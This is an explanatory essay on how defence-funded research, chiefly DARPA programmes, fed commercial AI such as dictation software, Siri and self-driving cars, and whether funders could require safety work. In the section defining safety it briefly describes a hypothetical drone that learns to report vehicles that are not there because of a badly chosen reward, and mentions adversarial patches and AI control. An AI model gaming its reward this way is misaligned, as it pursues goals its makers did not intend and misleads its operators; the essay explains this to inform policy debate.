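# Defence-funded research as a source of commercial AI, and whether military research programmes should require safety work

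## How do defence agencies fund research, and what counts as safety work?

Defence-funded research is scientific and technical work that universities, companies and government laboratories do with money from armed forces and intelligence agencies. In the United States the main funder is the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025). It accounted for half of all federal research and development spending in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) lists the internet, satellite positioning and automated voice recognition among the civilian technologies that grew out of research sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research.

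Artificial intelligence has also moved from defence-funded research into commercial use, which raises the question of whether the military should make safety work a condition of its research funding. The answer depends partly on where such a condition could attach in the chain of budgets, contracts and hand-overs. It also depends on what "safety" and "require" mean, because people use each word for several different things.

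### The budget categories and who spends the money

The Pentagon sorts its research and development budget by how close the work is to equipment in use. Sargent (2022), in *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)*, quotes the definitions from the Pentagon's financial rules. Basic research, category 6.1, is the study of fundamentals "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". Applied research, 6.2, looks for ways to meet a recognised need but stops short of developing a particular system. Advanced technology development, 6.3, tests components and prototypes in field experiments or simulations to show that a technology is feasible, rather than to produce hardware for service use.

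In speech recognition, for example, a study of why neural networks mistranscribe speech in unfamiliar accents would be basic research. A method for picking out a voice from engine noise would be applied research, and a prototype headset that soldiers test during an exercise would fall under 6.3.

These three categories make up what the Pentagon calls its science and technology budget. The Congressional Research Service calculates that they received $18.9 billion in fiscal year 2025, or 13% of research and development funding. Category 6.7, which covers upgrades to systems already in the field or approved for full production, received $51.8 billion.

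The order of the categories matters for safety. In the definitions that Sargent quotes, operational testing of production-standard equipment first appears at 6.5, when engineers prepare a system for manufacture. A research result that leaves the military pipeline at 6.2 and becomes a company's product does not reach that stage, so the Pentagon's operational testers will not catch its faults there.

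Several agencies fund early-stage research. The Office of Naval Research, the Army Research Office and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research fund science of interest to their own services, much of it at universities. DARPA, which the government created in 1958 partly in response to the Soviet Sputnik satellite, is separate from the services and may pursue ideas that meet no formal military requirement. It has about 100 programme managers and an annual budget of roughly $3.5 billion as of 2021. It has no laboratories of its own, so outside teams, known as performers, do the research. The Congressional Research Service reports that in fiscal year 2020 industry performed 62% of DARPA's research by value and universities 18%, while federal laboratories, other non-profit bodies and a few foreign organisations did the rest. Most of DARPA's 2021 budget went to applied research (39%) and advanced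 technology development (44%), with 15% going to basic research, known as 6.1 work.

The intelligence agencies have a counterpart, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and its founders modelled it on DARPA.

### A DARPA programme from idea to hand-over

DARPA organises its research into programmes that usually last three to five years, each run by a manager who serves for about as long. These managers invent programmes, may ignore peer review, and can stop projects that are going badly, although the agency's leadership has to agree. They have more freedom than managers at the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic science outside medicine, who generally inherit existing programmes and choose projects largely by the rankings of expert panels. Any safety condition at DARPA would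 therefore depend a good deal on the individual manager's judgement.

Before a programme starts, its proponents answer eight questions named after George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977. As DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* sets them out, they cover:

- what the researchers want to do, in plain language
- how people do it today, and where current practice falls short
- what is new in the approach, and why it should work
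- who would care if it succeeded
- what the risks are
- what it will cost
- how long it will take
- which mid-term and final "exams" will show success

The question most likely to cover safety reads, in full, "What are the risks?" DARPA introduces the list of questions with a remark about big rewards and big risks, which suggests that it mainly means the risk that the project fails and wastes the money. A manager can also consider whom a successful project might hurt, but the question doesn't require it.

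DARPA's Semantic Forensics programme, or SemaFor, which was set up to detect faked images, audio, video and text, illustrates the later steps. DARPA published the solicitation, a public document describing the research an agency wants, on 23 August 2019 and took proposals until 21 November. HigherGov's *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2019) reproduces the solicitation, in which DARPA noted that the generators of the time made mistakes of meaning, such as giving a face mismatched earrings. A forger has to get every such detail right, because a defender needs to find only one error. DARPA wanted algorithms that would detect a fake, infer where it came from and judge whether its maker meant harm.

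Awards followed about a year after the solicitation. SAM Daily's *HR001120C0129 Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2024) lists one contract, dated 7 August 2020, with the firm Systems & Technology Research. Edwards (2021) reported in *DARPA Names Research Teams to Develop Manipulated Media Detection Tools* that by March 2021 the company Kitware, the research institute SRI International, Purdue University and the University of California, Berkeley were leading four teams on the detection algorithms, and Lockheed Martin was leading another on a prototype system.

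DARPA can make an award as an ordinary procurement contract, a grant, a cooperative agreement, or an "other transaction". Other transactions are exempt from the government's procurement regulations, which appeals to companies that would otherwise stay away. The legal form of an award affects which conditions come with the money. DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-wide* (2023), a general call for AI and computing research, reserves the choice of form to the government's contracting officer and allows funding in phases, with later phases as options. It also asks proposers to name the product, event or milestone that will mark each task as complete.

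The programme manager sets milestones before work starts, and performers who miss them can lose their funding to a more promising project. In SemaFor, separate performers handled evaluation and supplied the test data and scoring software. According to DARPA's *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) Frequently Asked Questions* (2019), the first evaluation was due six months in. DARPA allowed a company to work on both the detectors and the prototype but did not extend that permission to the evaluators, which kept them separate from the teams they assessed.

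The last step is transition, DARPA's word for handing results to someone who will use them. In 2019 the agency expected SemaFor's users to be mainly intelligence agencies, parts of the Pentagon and the police, with social media platforms as a possibility. The programme ended in September 2024. DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) describes what followed: transfers to government, work with industry to sell the tools, an open-source catalogue, and an agreement for the Digital Safety Research Institute, a non-profit, to take over a public competition in detecting AI-made images. DARPA also hired the company Aptima to lead the commercial side, according to Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*.

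Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said in a 2024 interview at the Washington think tank CSIS (*The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*) that selling a tool commercially is sometimes the most efficient way to spread it through the Pentagon. A company with other customers can pay for upkeep that defence budgets often struggle to cover.

### Why researchers may normally publish

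Much military-funded science reaches the market more simply, through open publication. National Security Decision Directive 189, issued by the Reagan administration, still sets the policy, which is to keep publication of "fundamental research" unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". That term is broader than the budget's "basic research". It covers basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, but excludes proprietary research and industrial development. In a 2010 memo quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defence, repeated the rule that where national security demands control, "classification is the only appropriate mechanism".

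DARPA lets researchers publish fundamental work freely partly because that work is further removed from weapons. It restricts publication when research is highly likely to disclose how military systems perform, or manufacturing methods that are unique and critical to defence. General findings about learning algorithms seldom disclose either. Proposers may say whether they think their work is fundamental, but the government alone decides, and those working on non-fundamental projects need DARPA's permission before they publish. A single project can contain both kinds of work, for instance when a company builds a restricted prototype and a university subcontractor does open research for it.

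The Pentagon has tightened its rules on research partners without closing off publication. A January 2026 memo, summarised in AIP's *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026), bars funding for listed Chinese military companies and orders annual spot checks on at least a quarter of ordinary fundamental research awards and on every award that already carries security measures. Even fundamental research, the least restricted category of defence research, therefore comes with conditions. These bind the organisation doing the research, but not a company that reads the published paper and builds a product from it.

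### Four things people call safety

Safety work, in the broad sense, is research, testing or review meant to keep an AI system from causing harm that its makers or users did not intend. The term covers at least four activities, and an imaginary drone with software that recognises vehicles in camera images can illustrate them all.

The oldest meaning of safety in engineering is preventing accidents, such as software mistaking an ambulance for an army truck in fog. Engineers do this largely through assurance, which means testing a system in the conditions it will meet and collecting evidence that it behaves as specified there.

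An enemy can also attack a drone's recognition system in clear weather by putting a printed pattern on a tank. Turek explained that such a pattern, called an "adversarial patch", can make the system miss an object altogether or mistake a tank for a school bus. This is a security problem, and the ability to keep working under such attack is called adversarial robustness. AI systems also have the ordinary weaknesses of software, so a defence against patches does not make the drone hard to hack.

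A drone might work perfectly while its owners use it to follow citizens who have done nothing wrong. That possibility is a matter for legal and ethical review rather than better engineering. Much of this review is labelled ELSI, for ethical, legal and societal implications, and DARPA has its own ELSI effort. The classic case is Total Information Awareness, a DARPA programme of the early 2000s that aimed to find terrorists by searching a very large database. Critics objected to what it would do to Americans' privacy if it succeeded. Congress limited its funds in 2003.

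Finally, the developers may have trained the software with a reward for every vehicle it reports, so it learned to report vehicles that are not there. It pursues a goal its makers did not intend, even though nobody attacked it and no part broke. Many AI researchers now use "safety" or "alignment" to mean research on making AI systems do what people intend. This research includes interpretability, meaning methods for finding out why a model produces its outputs, and AI control, which tries to keep a system within set bounds even if its goals differ from those of its operators.

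These kinds of work overlap in practice, since a badly chosen reward can also lead to an accident. But success in one often does little for another, and a phrase such as "safe, secure, and trustworthy", which DARPA uses for the AI it wants, does not specify which kind a project has to deliver. SemaFor is a borderline case. It protects people from AI-made fakes, which is safety work in the everyday sense. But it guards against other people's deliberate misuse of AI, such as a fake video made to deceive voters, and does not make the AI system that produced the video any safer.

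### What "require" and "dual use" can mean

A safety requirement is a condition of funding that obliges a research project to do safety work. It can also take different forms. It may require review by someone outside the team who examines the plan and can object. Pentagon-funded research on human subjects already works this way, since no money may go to that part of a project until an ethics board and then a defence office have approved it. It may require the project to pass a test, with funding at stake. DARPA has experience running tests from SemaFor's scored evaluations, though these measured how well the detectors worked and not whether they could do harm. Or it may require the project to spend a share of every award, say five per cent, on safety research.

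A team can meet one of these duties and gain little, since it may leave its work unchanged after a review or spend its five per cent without finding anything. A testing requirement is harder to meet as a formality, but someone must first define what counts as passing, and a 6.1 project with no application in view may have no system to test.

"Dual use" has two senses that are easy to confuse in arguments about military AI. In one, a technology is dual-use if it can serve both benefit and harm, as a detector of fakes can. Turek described how a generative adversarial network, an early kind of image generator, learns by competing against a second network that tries to spot its fakes. A forger could in principle use a published detector to train a generator in the same way. In the older sense, common in export control and defence policy, a technology is dual-use if it has both civil and military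 uses. For example, a newsroom and an intelligence agency can run the same detector without either intending harm. This older sense applies when a company turns defence research into a commercial product.

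## Which commercial AI technologies came out of defence-funded research?

Dictation software, phone assistants and self-driving cars all grew partly out of defence-funded projects, but the research reached the market by different routes. Students from military-funded laboratories took their skills into industry. Some researchers founded companies based on their results, and at least one of those companies relied partly on government contracts until it had a product that sold widely. DARPA also ran shared tests and prize races, which attracted teams from well outside its usual circle of contractors. In nearly every case the funder set goals for what a machine should be able to do, and those goals seldom included safety or security.

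### The founding laboratories

Artificial intelligence began with private rather than military money. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field, and IBM and Bell Laboratories lent it researchers and credibility, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing. IBM then lost interest, and an internal company report from about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI. From the 1960s to the 1990s, DARPA provided most US funding for AI.

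In 1957 the Office of Naval Research began paying Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, to develop the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks. By September 1961 it had awarded his group contracts worth about $153,000.

*Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) explains how the machine worked. An image fell on a grid of 400 light sensors, which sent signals through effectively random wiring to a layer of "association units". Each unit switched on only if its total input passed a threshold. It then sent a signal to the response units, which gave the machine's answer. The machine learned by changing the strength of these last signals, based on how well each association unit had previously done at switching on its response. To teach the machine to tell squares from triangles, an operator showed it examples and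 either forced the right answer or corrected wrong ones, while small electric motors adjusted the stored signal strengths.

The Navy was making strong claims about Rosenblatt's machine well before it was finished. The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958), published about a year before the machine was due, said the chance of correct recognition could become "virtually perfect". At that point Rosenblatt had only simulated the design on an IBM computer.

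By March 1963 the Navy was withdrawing its money from the perceptron. *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2022) uses declassified CIA documents to reconstruct what happened next. The National Photographic Interpretation Center, a possible early customer, considered taking the machine over. Its analysts were working huge amounts of overtime on film from spy planes and satellites, and its head of research, John Cain, hoped software could pick out the many photographs in which nothing had changed, so analysts could concentrate on the rest. But machines of this type needed someone to standardise the scale and orientation of every image first. The centre tried the technology, found it inadequate, and left the perceptron out of its next research contract in January 1966. The machine went to the Smithsonian Institution a year later.

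The Navy's stated aims for the perceptron were all about recognition and learning. The closest thing to a safety measure in the operators' manual is advice on setting two switches to prevent accidental changes to the machine's memory.

The first arrangement at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was a spoken agreement in 1957 between two young mathematicians, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, and the director of a military-funded electronics laboratory. McCarthy and Minsky obtained a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return helped to supervise six graduate students.

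The scale of defence funding changed in 1962, when DARPA opened its Information Processing Techniques Office. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) explains that the agency founded the office as a step towards a flexible military command and control system. Its first director, J.C.R. Licklider, interpreted that purpose broadly and supported work on language, pattern recognition, theorem proving and graphics. Project MAC, a computing project at MIT, received $2.3 million a year from DARPA and spent about a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives. Licklider also funded a similar project at Stanford, according to Defense Media Network's *DARPA and the Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*.

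DARPA also funded Shakey, a robot built by the Stanford Research Institute (now SRI International) from 1966 to 1972. DARPA's long-term aim was a machine that could collect and transmit battlefield information. Shakey itself moved boxes around a few rooms. If an operator told it to push a box off a platform, it had to infer that it should first roll up a ramp and that it might have to clear an obstacle from its path.

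Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *DARPA's Impact on AI*, call Shakey the first robot able to perceive and reason about its surroundings. This is an insiders' account, since all three worked on DARPA's AI programmes and the agency supported their article. Shakey never became a commercial product, but methods developed for it lasted, including a planning system that worked backwards from a goal to the steps needed to reach it.

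AI methods left these laboratories mainly through the people who trained there. The National Research Council credits DARPA's long support with producing many PhD graduates, who spread AI research to other universities and carried its methods into commercial markets. At Stanford, Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues began DENDRAL in 1965 with an initial grant from NASA and later money from DARPA. The program used rules from chemistry to work out the structure of molecules. It led to MYCIN, which used about 600 rules to diagnose bacterial infections and got 69% of a set of test cases right, about as many as human experts did.

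MYCIN's developers kept the medical rules separate from the software that applied them, so other people could replace those rules with rules for a different field. In the 1980s, companies sold this kind of software without the rules, as "shells". Customers found the resulting "expert systems" hard to keep up to date. The systems also gave bizarre answers to unusual inputs, which Defense Media Network counts among the reasons for the disappointment with AI late in that decade.

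That brittleness is a safety problem in the assurance sense, but fixing it doesn't seem to have been anyone's research goal in the 1960s. Licklider wanted better command systems, and the researchers wanted to understand intelligence. DARPA's early grants also had few written objectives, so an outsider had little to check.

### The Mansfield Amendment and the cuts of the 1970s

Congress curtailed this freedom in November 1969, during the Vietnam War, when it passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Pentagon to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. The amendment came out of public concern about the military's dominance of academic science, not about the safety of the technology. But it placed a condition on all of the Pentagon's basic research at once, and it changed what managers were willing to fund. The National Research Council found that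 military support for basic research fell quickly in some areas and often shifted towards applications. Several basic computing programmes moved to the National Science Foundation.

Lawrence Roberts, who took over DARPA's computing office in the same year, gave AI its own budget line. That made the spending more visible, so he had to justify it to the Pentagon and Congress, and researchers had to supply interim reports and tangible results. Funding for the laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon University did not fall by much, and their main loss was the freedom to choose their own questions.

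In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill published a sceptical survey of AI that was especially critical of robotics. The Pentagon responded by setting up its own review panel, whose findings reached George Heilmeier, who later became director of DARPA. DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI in particular. In August 1975 an official told McCarthy, by then at Stanford, that headquarters would not fund formal reasoning at the level he wanted, because studying mathematical proofs had little bearing on tangible defence problems.

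How much the Lighthill report contributed to this is disputed. The computer scientist Saul Amarel maintained that it had no effect in the United States, and the pressure for military relevance had begun before it appeared.

### Speech recognition

Roberts started DARPA's first large speech programme, Speech Understanding Research, in 1971, in the middle of these changes. He went against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee and committed $3 million a year for five years. He wanted a computer that could follow continuous speech, meaning ordinary talk without pauses between words, from any speaker and with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. His advisers persuaded him to accept an easier target of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people.

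Five main groups took part: Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation, and the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN). At the end of the five years, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems and BBN one. Nobody tested the system that SRI and the System Development Corporation built together.

Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the target and may have beaten it. DARPA and the researchers had not settled the details of the test at the outset, so they could not agree on what the results meant. Some people, including managers at DARPA, believed the programme had failed, and the agency ended it without the five-year continuation that Roberts had planned. Licklider thought the programme had met its main objectives but had not produced a conspicuously good device.

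Licklider had also suspected that a computer might master speech before people understood how speech recognition works. In a passage quoted in Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, he wrote that the technology might have so many small parts that even the machine's owner would not understand it. Interpretability research now addresses a similar problem. Licklider raised it as a scientific curiosity, though, and the programme's target concerned vocabulary, speakers and noise.

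The programme's best-known commercial result came from two students, James and Janet Baker, who had moved to Carnegie Mellon because it had the computers and speech experts that their previous university lacked. Most teams tried to program in knowledge of grammar and of what a speaker was likely to mean, but the Bakers relied on statistics alone, using a technique called a hidden Markov model.

Such a model treats speech as a chain of sounds that the computer cannot observe directly. It contains estimates of how likely one sound is to follow another, and of how likely each sound is to produce a given stretch of the recording. The program looks for the chain that best explains the recording. Probabilities for sequences of words also help it choose between phrases that sound alike. "Ice cream" and "I scream" sound nearly identical, but after "a bowl of" the first is far more likely.

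L.E. Baum and J.A. Eagon, who often get credit for introducing the theory of hidden Markov models, worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon.

The Bakers finished their doctorates in 1975 and went to IBM, where their program needed about an hour to decode one sentence. They grew impatient with the company's reluctance to sell something simpler, spent a few years at an Exxon subsidiary, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. The firm supported itself with custom projects, early products and government research contracts. It received the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986, and another federal award in 1993 supported work on continuous speech for desktop and hand-held computers. In 1997 Dragon released NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, and IBM released its own program within weeks. Together the two companies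 sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year.

More than twenty years passed between the Bakers' student work and that product. Defence money first paid to train the founders and later provided income for their company. Industry also did a good deal. IBM continued its speech research after DARPA stopped in 1976, and the National Research Council judged that IBM's work on the statistics of language contributed enormously to the field.

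DARPA returned to speech research in 1984, and this time managers and researchers agreed in advance on test methods and criteria. Every year, the agency and the National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology) scored systems on the same tasks and material. Groups without DARPA contracts also took part, including AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI.

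Everyone could see which technique had scored best, so the other teams quickly copied it, and it soon appeared in products. The broker Charles Schwab, for example, used DARPA-funded technology for a telephone service that recognised the names of 13,000 securities. SRI's *75 Years of Innovation* recounts how SRI's speech work led to the spin-off Nuance, whose technology Siri later used.

The National Research Council thought the shared tests might also have narrowed the range of approaches, and critics took them as a sign that DARPA cared less about basic research than it once had. Shared tests concentrate effort on whatever they measure, which in this case was how well systems recognised speech. Neither safety nor security appears among the programme's reported goals.

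### Strategic Computing and two failures

The new speech research was part of a much larger programme, Strategic Computing, which DARPA announced in 1983 and committed $1 billion to over a planned ten years. Federal spending on AI research, including this programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. About 60% of the programme's money went to industry, mostly to established defence contractors. DARPA chose three military applications to drive the research: an Autonomous Land Vehicle for the Army, a Pilot's Associate for the Air Force and a battle management system for the Navy.

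The Autonomous Land Vehicle was a large eight-wheeled truck with a television camera and a laser scanner. Martin Marietta, the main contractor, received an initial $10.6 million in 1984 for 42 months of work, with SRI, Carnegie Mellon and others as subcontractors. In August 1987 the vehicle made the first cross-country drive in which a computer did the steering using the vehicle's own sensors. Over about a year of trials it reached 5 kilometres an hour and completed roughly three quarters of its test runs. Its computers could not process images quickly and accurately enough for it to do much better, and DARPA cancelled the project in 1988.

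A human supervisor had a dead-man switch that could halt the vehicle if it did something unexpected. This was practical safety work, and it presumably protected the people at the test site. But the switch was part of the trial equipment, and the performance objectives were about driving.

The Pilot's Associate was supposed to act as a virtual crew member in the back seat of a fighter. Its software would track the state of the aircraft and the tactical situation, suggest manoeuvres and work out what the pilot intended. Lockheed's team built it from five expert systems and took great care that these could exchange data. But when the engineers connected them, each system followed its own strategy, and they gave the pilot conflicting advice. The team responded by making all five use a shared map of plans and goals.

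Brachman and colleagues present this as an engineering lesson, but it also matters for assurance, because tests of the separate parts had not shown how the whole system would behave. The software also had no general way to reason about geometry, for instance to recognise an enemy manoeuvre and predict where it would lead. DARPA never delivered the system to pilots.

Strategic Computing also drew private money into AI, and some of that investment failed. Several firms built expensive computers designed to run LISP, the programming language McCarthy had invented for AI. Military demand had helped create a market for these machines, but the industry collapsed when cheaper civilian workstations caught up with them.

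The military also benefited directly from AI research. A former DARPA director reportedly said that DART, a system for planning the movement of troops and supplies in the 1990–91 Gulf War, had repaid all of the agency's spending on AI.

### From an office assistant to Siri

DARPA returned to computer assistants in 2003 with its Personalized Assistant that Learns programme. SRI led the largest project, CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes). According to SRI's *Artificial intelligence*, the programme cost $150 million over five years and involved more than 300 researchers at 22 institutions. But Adam Cheyer, CALO's chief architect, remembers more than 400 people from over 25 universities.

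The military purpose was to help commanders and their staff manage information. Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010) reports that DARPA nevertheless asked for an assistant for ordinary offices, because an office was the one setting all the researchers knew. They could use the software themselves and notice its faults. CALO collected the documents a user needed for a meeting, transcribed the discussion, kept track of who had promised what, and drafted slides. Other members of the programme adapted the technology for military commanders.

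DARPA tested the CALO assistant every year and could stop the work if the result was poor. The test measured how much CALO improved after a week of learning from its users. Brachman and colleagues concede that trying to pass was often frustrating and sometimes counterproductive.

Siri also depended on Vanguard, a separate SRI study, unrelated to defence, of why mobile phone companies were earning so little from data services. Norman Winarsky and his colleague William Mark, who led CALO, concluded that the services were too hard to use, and an assistant that understood requests seemed to be the solution. Companies in the industry began to sponsor some of the research.

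The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 made it easy for SRI to act on this, because it gave universities, non-profit organisations and small businesses the rights to inventions they make with federal money. SRI also had an established procedure for turning research into companies, in which a commercialisation board examined the market, the patents and the competition. SRI started more than 2,000 projects a year and spun off only three or four companies. Winarsky told Xconomy that the government "is almost never the right market" for the innovations it pays for.

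SRI set Siri up as a separate company in 2007. The start-up raised $24 million in two rounds, according to SRI's *Siri*, and released its iPhone app on 4 February 2010. News that Apple had bought the company came on 28 April, and in October 2011 Apple built Siri into the iPhone 4S.

Siri contained much less than DARPA had paid for. Cheyer and his colleagues based it on Active Ontologies, a lightweight toolkit they had developed to connect parts of CALO, and on joint work with the Swiss university EPFL. Still, Cheyer believes that today's assistants would not exist without DARPA's sustained support. As a founder of Siri, he knows the history well, but he also has reason to be grateful to DARPA. The phone companies' interest suggests that somebody might have built an assistant anyway, perhaps later.

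CALO is the clearest case of a project with something like safety among its goals. In an older version of its project page, SRI says that researchers used the software during development partly to make sure that "requirements such as privacy, security, and trust were met". CALO was also supposed to explain its actions and respond robustly to surprise, which a safety researcher today would recognise as relevant. SRI does not describe a test for any of these goals, whereas failing the annual test of learning could end the project. Nothing in SRI's account suggests that the company that sold Siri had to meet the privacy and security requirements.

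### The driverless races

While CALO was running, DARPA tried a different method for developing self-driving vehicles, a problem the Autonomous Land Vehicle project had not solved. In 2004 it offered a $1 million prize for a vehicle that could drive itself along a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert, from Barstow in California to Primm in Nevada. The agency received 106 applications and chose 15 finalists, none of which got farther than nine miles.

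Eighteen months later DARPA doubled the prize and set a 132-mile desert course in Nevada, and 195 teams entered. Stanford's car, Stanley, won. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, counts five finishers, while Brachman and colleagues give four in one passage and six in another. Even four finishers showed that a task that had looked impossible the year before was feasible.

DARPA added urban traffic for its 2007 Urban Challenge, and six teams completed the course. Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, won the $2 million first prize. Stanford received $1 million and Virginia Tech $500,000.

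Stanley combined readings from five laser scanners, a camera, radar and satellite positioning into a map of the ground ahead. It then planned a path and adjusted its steering and speed. Thrun's team attributed much of the car's success to extensive testing and to machine learning, which they used before and during the race. They also built in a wireless emergency stop and a program that monitored the rest of the software for faults.

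These were sensible precautions for a car with no driver. But DARPA's stated challenge in the desert was to finish the course, and the prizes rewarded the teams that did it best. In 2007 the cars had to drive in traffic, which made safety more central to the task, because a car that hits other vehicles is also failing at driving. Six cars finishing one course is little evidence of how often such a car would crash in years of ordinary use.

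DARPA paid out $5.5 million in prizes over the three races, about half the value of the Autonomous Land Vehicle's first contract, even before adjusting for inflation. That sum excludes the cost of running the races and whatever the teams spent on their vehicles. The prizes attracted many people who would never have answered an ordinary solicitation. But the races probably benefited from fifteen years of progress in sensors, computers and machine learning, so the comparison does not prove that prizes work better than contracts.

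The technology reached industry through the people who had built the cars. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, was in the crowd when Stanley won. A few years later he persuaded Thrun to start the company's self-driving car project, now called Waymo. Most of the early team had competed in the races, including Chris Urmson, who had directed Carnegie Mellon's winning team, Michael Montemerlo, who had led the work on Stanley's software, and Anthony Levandowski, who had built a self-riding motorcycle.

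Thrun writes that self-driving cars would not exist without DARPA. Like Cheyer, he benefited from the agency's support, and one case cannot show what would have happened without it, so economists look for the effect of defence research across whole industries. Still, the races have the clearest link to commercial products of the cases here, since many of the people who built the prize cars were building commercial ones within a few years.

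### Tools beneath other software

Some defence-funded work reached the market as a method or a language that other programs use, and buyers seldom know it is there. LISP is an early example. McCarthy developed it at the MIT project with help from Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. Because LISP programs constantly create and discard lists of symbols, the language needed a way to reclaim unused memory automatically. Later languages, most notably Java, adopted the idea.

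Automatic memory management also prevents some of the errors that attackers exploit to break into software. The designers of LISP needed it to make their language work and were not trying to improve security. Research can therefore make software safer without anyone intending it to, although nobody could have relied on this benefit in advance.

Planning routes for Shakey led to another widely used tool, A* (pronounced "A-star"), which SRI's researchers published in 1968. They needed to find the shortest path between two places on a map of the robot's rooms. A* explores the most promising options first, ranking each by the distance already covered plus an estimate of the distance still to go. If the estimate never exceeds the true distance, A* is sure to find a shortest path. It can plan routes for delivery robots as easily as for military vehicles.

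CALO left a similar legacy. Its researchers published papers and code on several statistical methods, including conditional random fields and latent Dirichlet allocation. The first labels items in a sequence, such as names in a sentence, and the second sorts documents by topic. Anyone could learn these methods from the open literature without dealing with DARPA. Many other groups worked on the same methods, so CALO's contribution is hard to isolate.

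Research funded by civilian agencies also led to tools of this kind. Microsoft's Lumiere project estimated when users needed help and became the basis of the assistant in Office 97. As students at Stanford, some of its researchers had worked on NASA-sponsored systems that chose what information to show pilots and flight engineers. The National Research Council describes this case alongside DARPA's, and the work moved from student project to company in much the same way.

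The perceptron, an early neural network, is the largest of these contributions and also the most distant. Rosenblatt's 1958 paper introducing it acknowledged the Office of Naval Research as the sponsor of his theory, and O'Connor traces the software that now recognises objects in satellite images back to his machine. Development between the two was far from continuous. In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published a book on the mathematical limits of simple perceptrons. For example, a network with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot learn to answer yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Additional layers remove this limit, but the book helped to discourage funding for neural networks for many years.

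O'Connor adds that the machine needed faster processors, far more training images and much more storage than anyone had in Rosenblatt's lifetime. Enough storage became available late in the twentieth century, but fast enough processors and enough images came only in the twenty-first. A safety test in the Navy's original contract would have had to assess a device that could barely tell simple shapes apart, some fifty years before systems based on it were good enough to sell.

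## How much of commercial AI does defence money explain, then and now?

Defence agencies paid for early work behind dictation software, Siri and self-driving cars, but industry might have produced the same things anyway, perhaps a few years later. How much difference the money made depends on what would have happened without it, which economists call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual for a single invention, but researchers can estimate it when many firms or industries receive different amounts of public money for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

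Safety conditions attached to defence research money can affect commercial AI only to the extent that the money does. A company that would have built the same product without a grant can avoid the conditions by turning the grant down.

### Why famous successes mislead

DARPA publicly points to successes such as the internet and its early investments in mRNA vaccines, and writes that "our results speak for themselves". Such a list leaves out the failures, several of which the Congressional Research Service names. In the 1970s DARPA supported research into telepathy and psychokinesis as ways to spy at a distance. It also paid for a "mechanical elephant" to carry loads through the jungles of Vietnam, which its director called a "damn fool" project and stopped before Congress could look into it. In 2011 an experimental hypersonic vehicle exploded nine minutes into a planned 30-minute flight.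 In 2020 the agency closed a rocket-launch competition without a winner after the only team that competed called off its launch.

DARPA looks for risky ideas, and one large success can justify the money spent on many failures, so failures like these do not prove that the agency wastes money. But unless we know how many projects failed and what they cost, we can't work out what an average dollar achieved.

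Even a complete list of failures wouldn't show what would have happened without defence money. If DARPA had published the outcome of every speech project it funded, readers could calculate a success rate, but they still wouldn't know whether IBM, which had its own speech research, would have reached the same products by itself. DARPA also tries to pick the best researchers, who would probably have done well with other funding.

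### Does public money replace private research?

If industry would have done the research anyway, public money should mostly replace private money. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) tested this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* using data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual firms in France. In both datasets, they compared government funding with the research that firms later paid for themselves.

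Simply comparing public and private research spending would not show whether one affects the other. Governments may favour industries that are already growing, so both kinds of spending would rise together even if neither caused the other. Or they may support struggling industries, which would hide a real effect. The economists therefore used defence research as an "instrument", something that moves government funding but has no other link to the outcome. Defence budgets often change because of wars, threats or elections, which have little to do with whether electronics firms have good commercial ideas that year. The economists predicted changes in defence research and used only the part of government funding that moved with their prediction.

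Moretti and colleagues found that a 10% rise in government-funded research leads, on average, to a 5% to 6% rise in privately funded research, an effect economists call "crowding in". In an industry with $100 million of private research and $10 million of public research, another $1 million of public money is a 10% rise, and the estimate implies that firms would add $5 million to $6 million of their own. Firms in the same industry in other countries also spent more on research, and the extra private research raised productivity.

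This is fairly strong evidence that defence research funding does more than pay for what industry had already planned, but it is an average over many industries and does not separate out AI. It also measures how much research firms do, not what kind. A safety condition would apply only to the public $1 million in the example, and the firms could spend the other $5 million or $6 million as they liked.

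### Open and tightly specified grants

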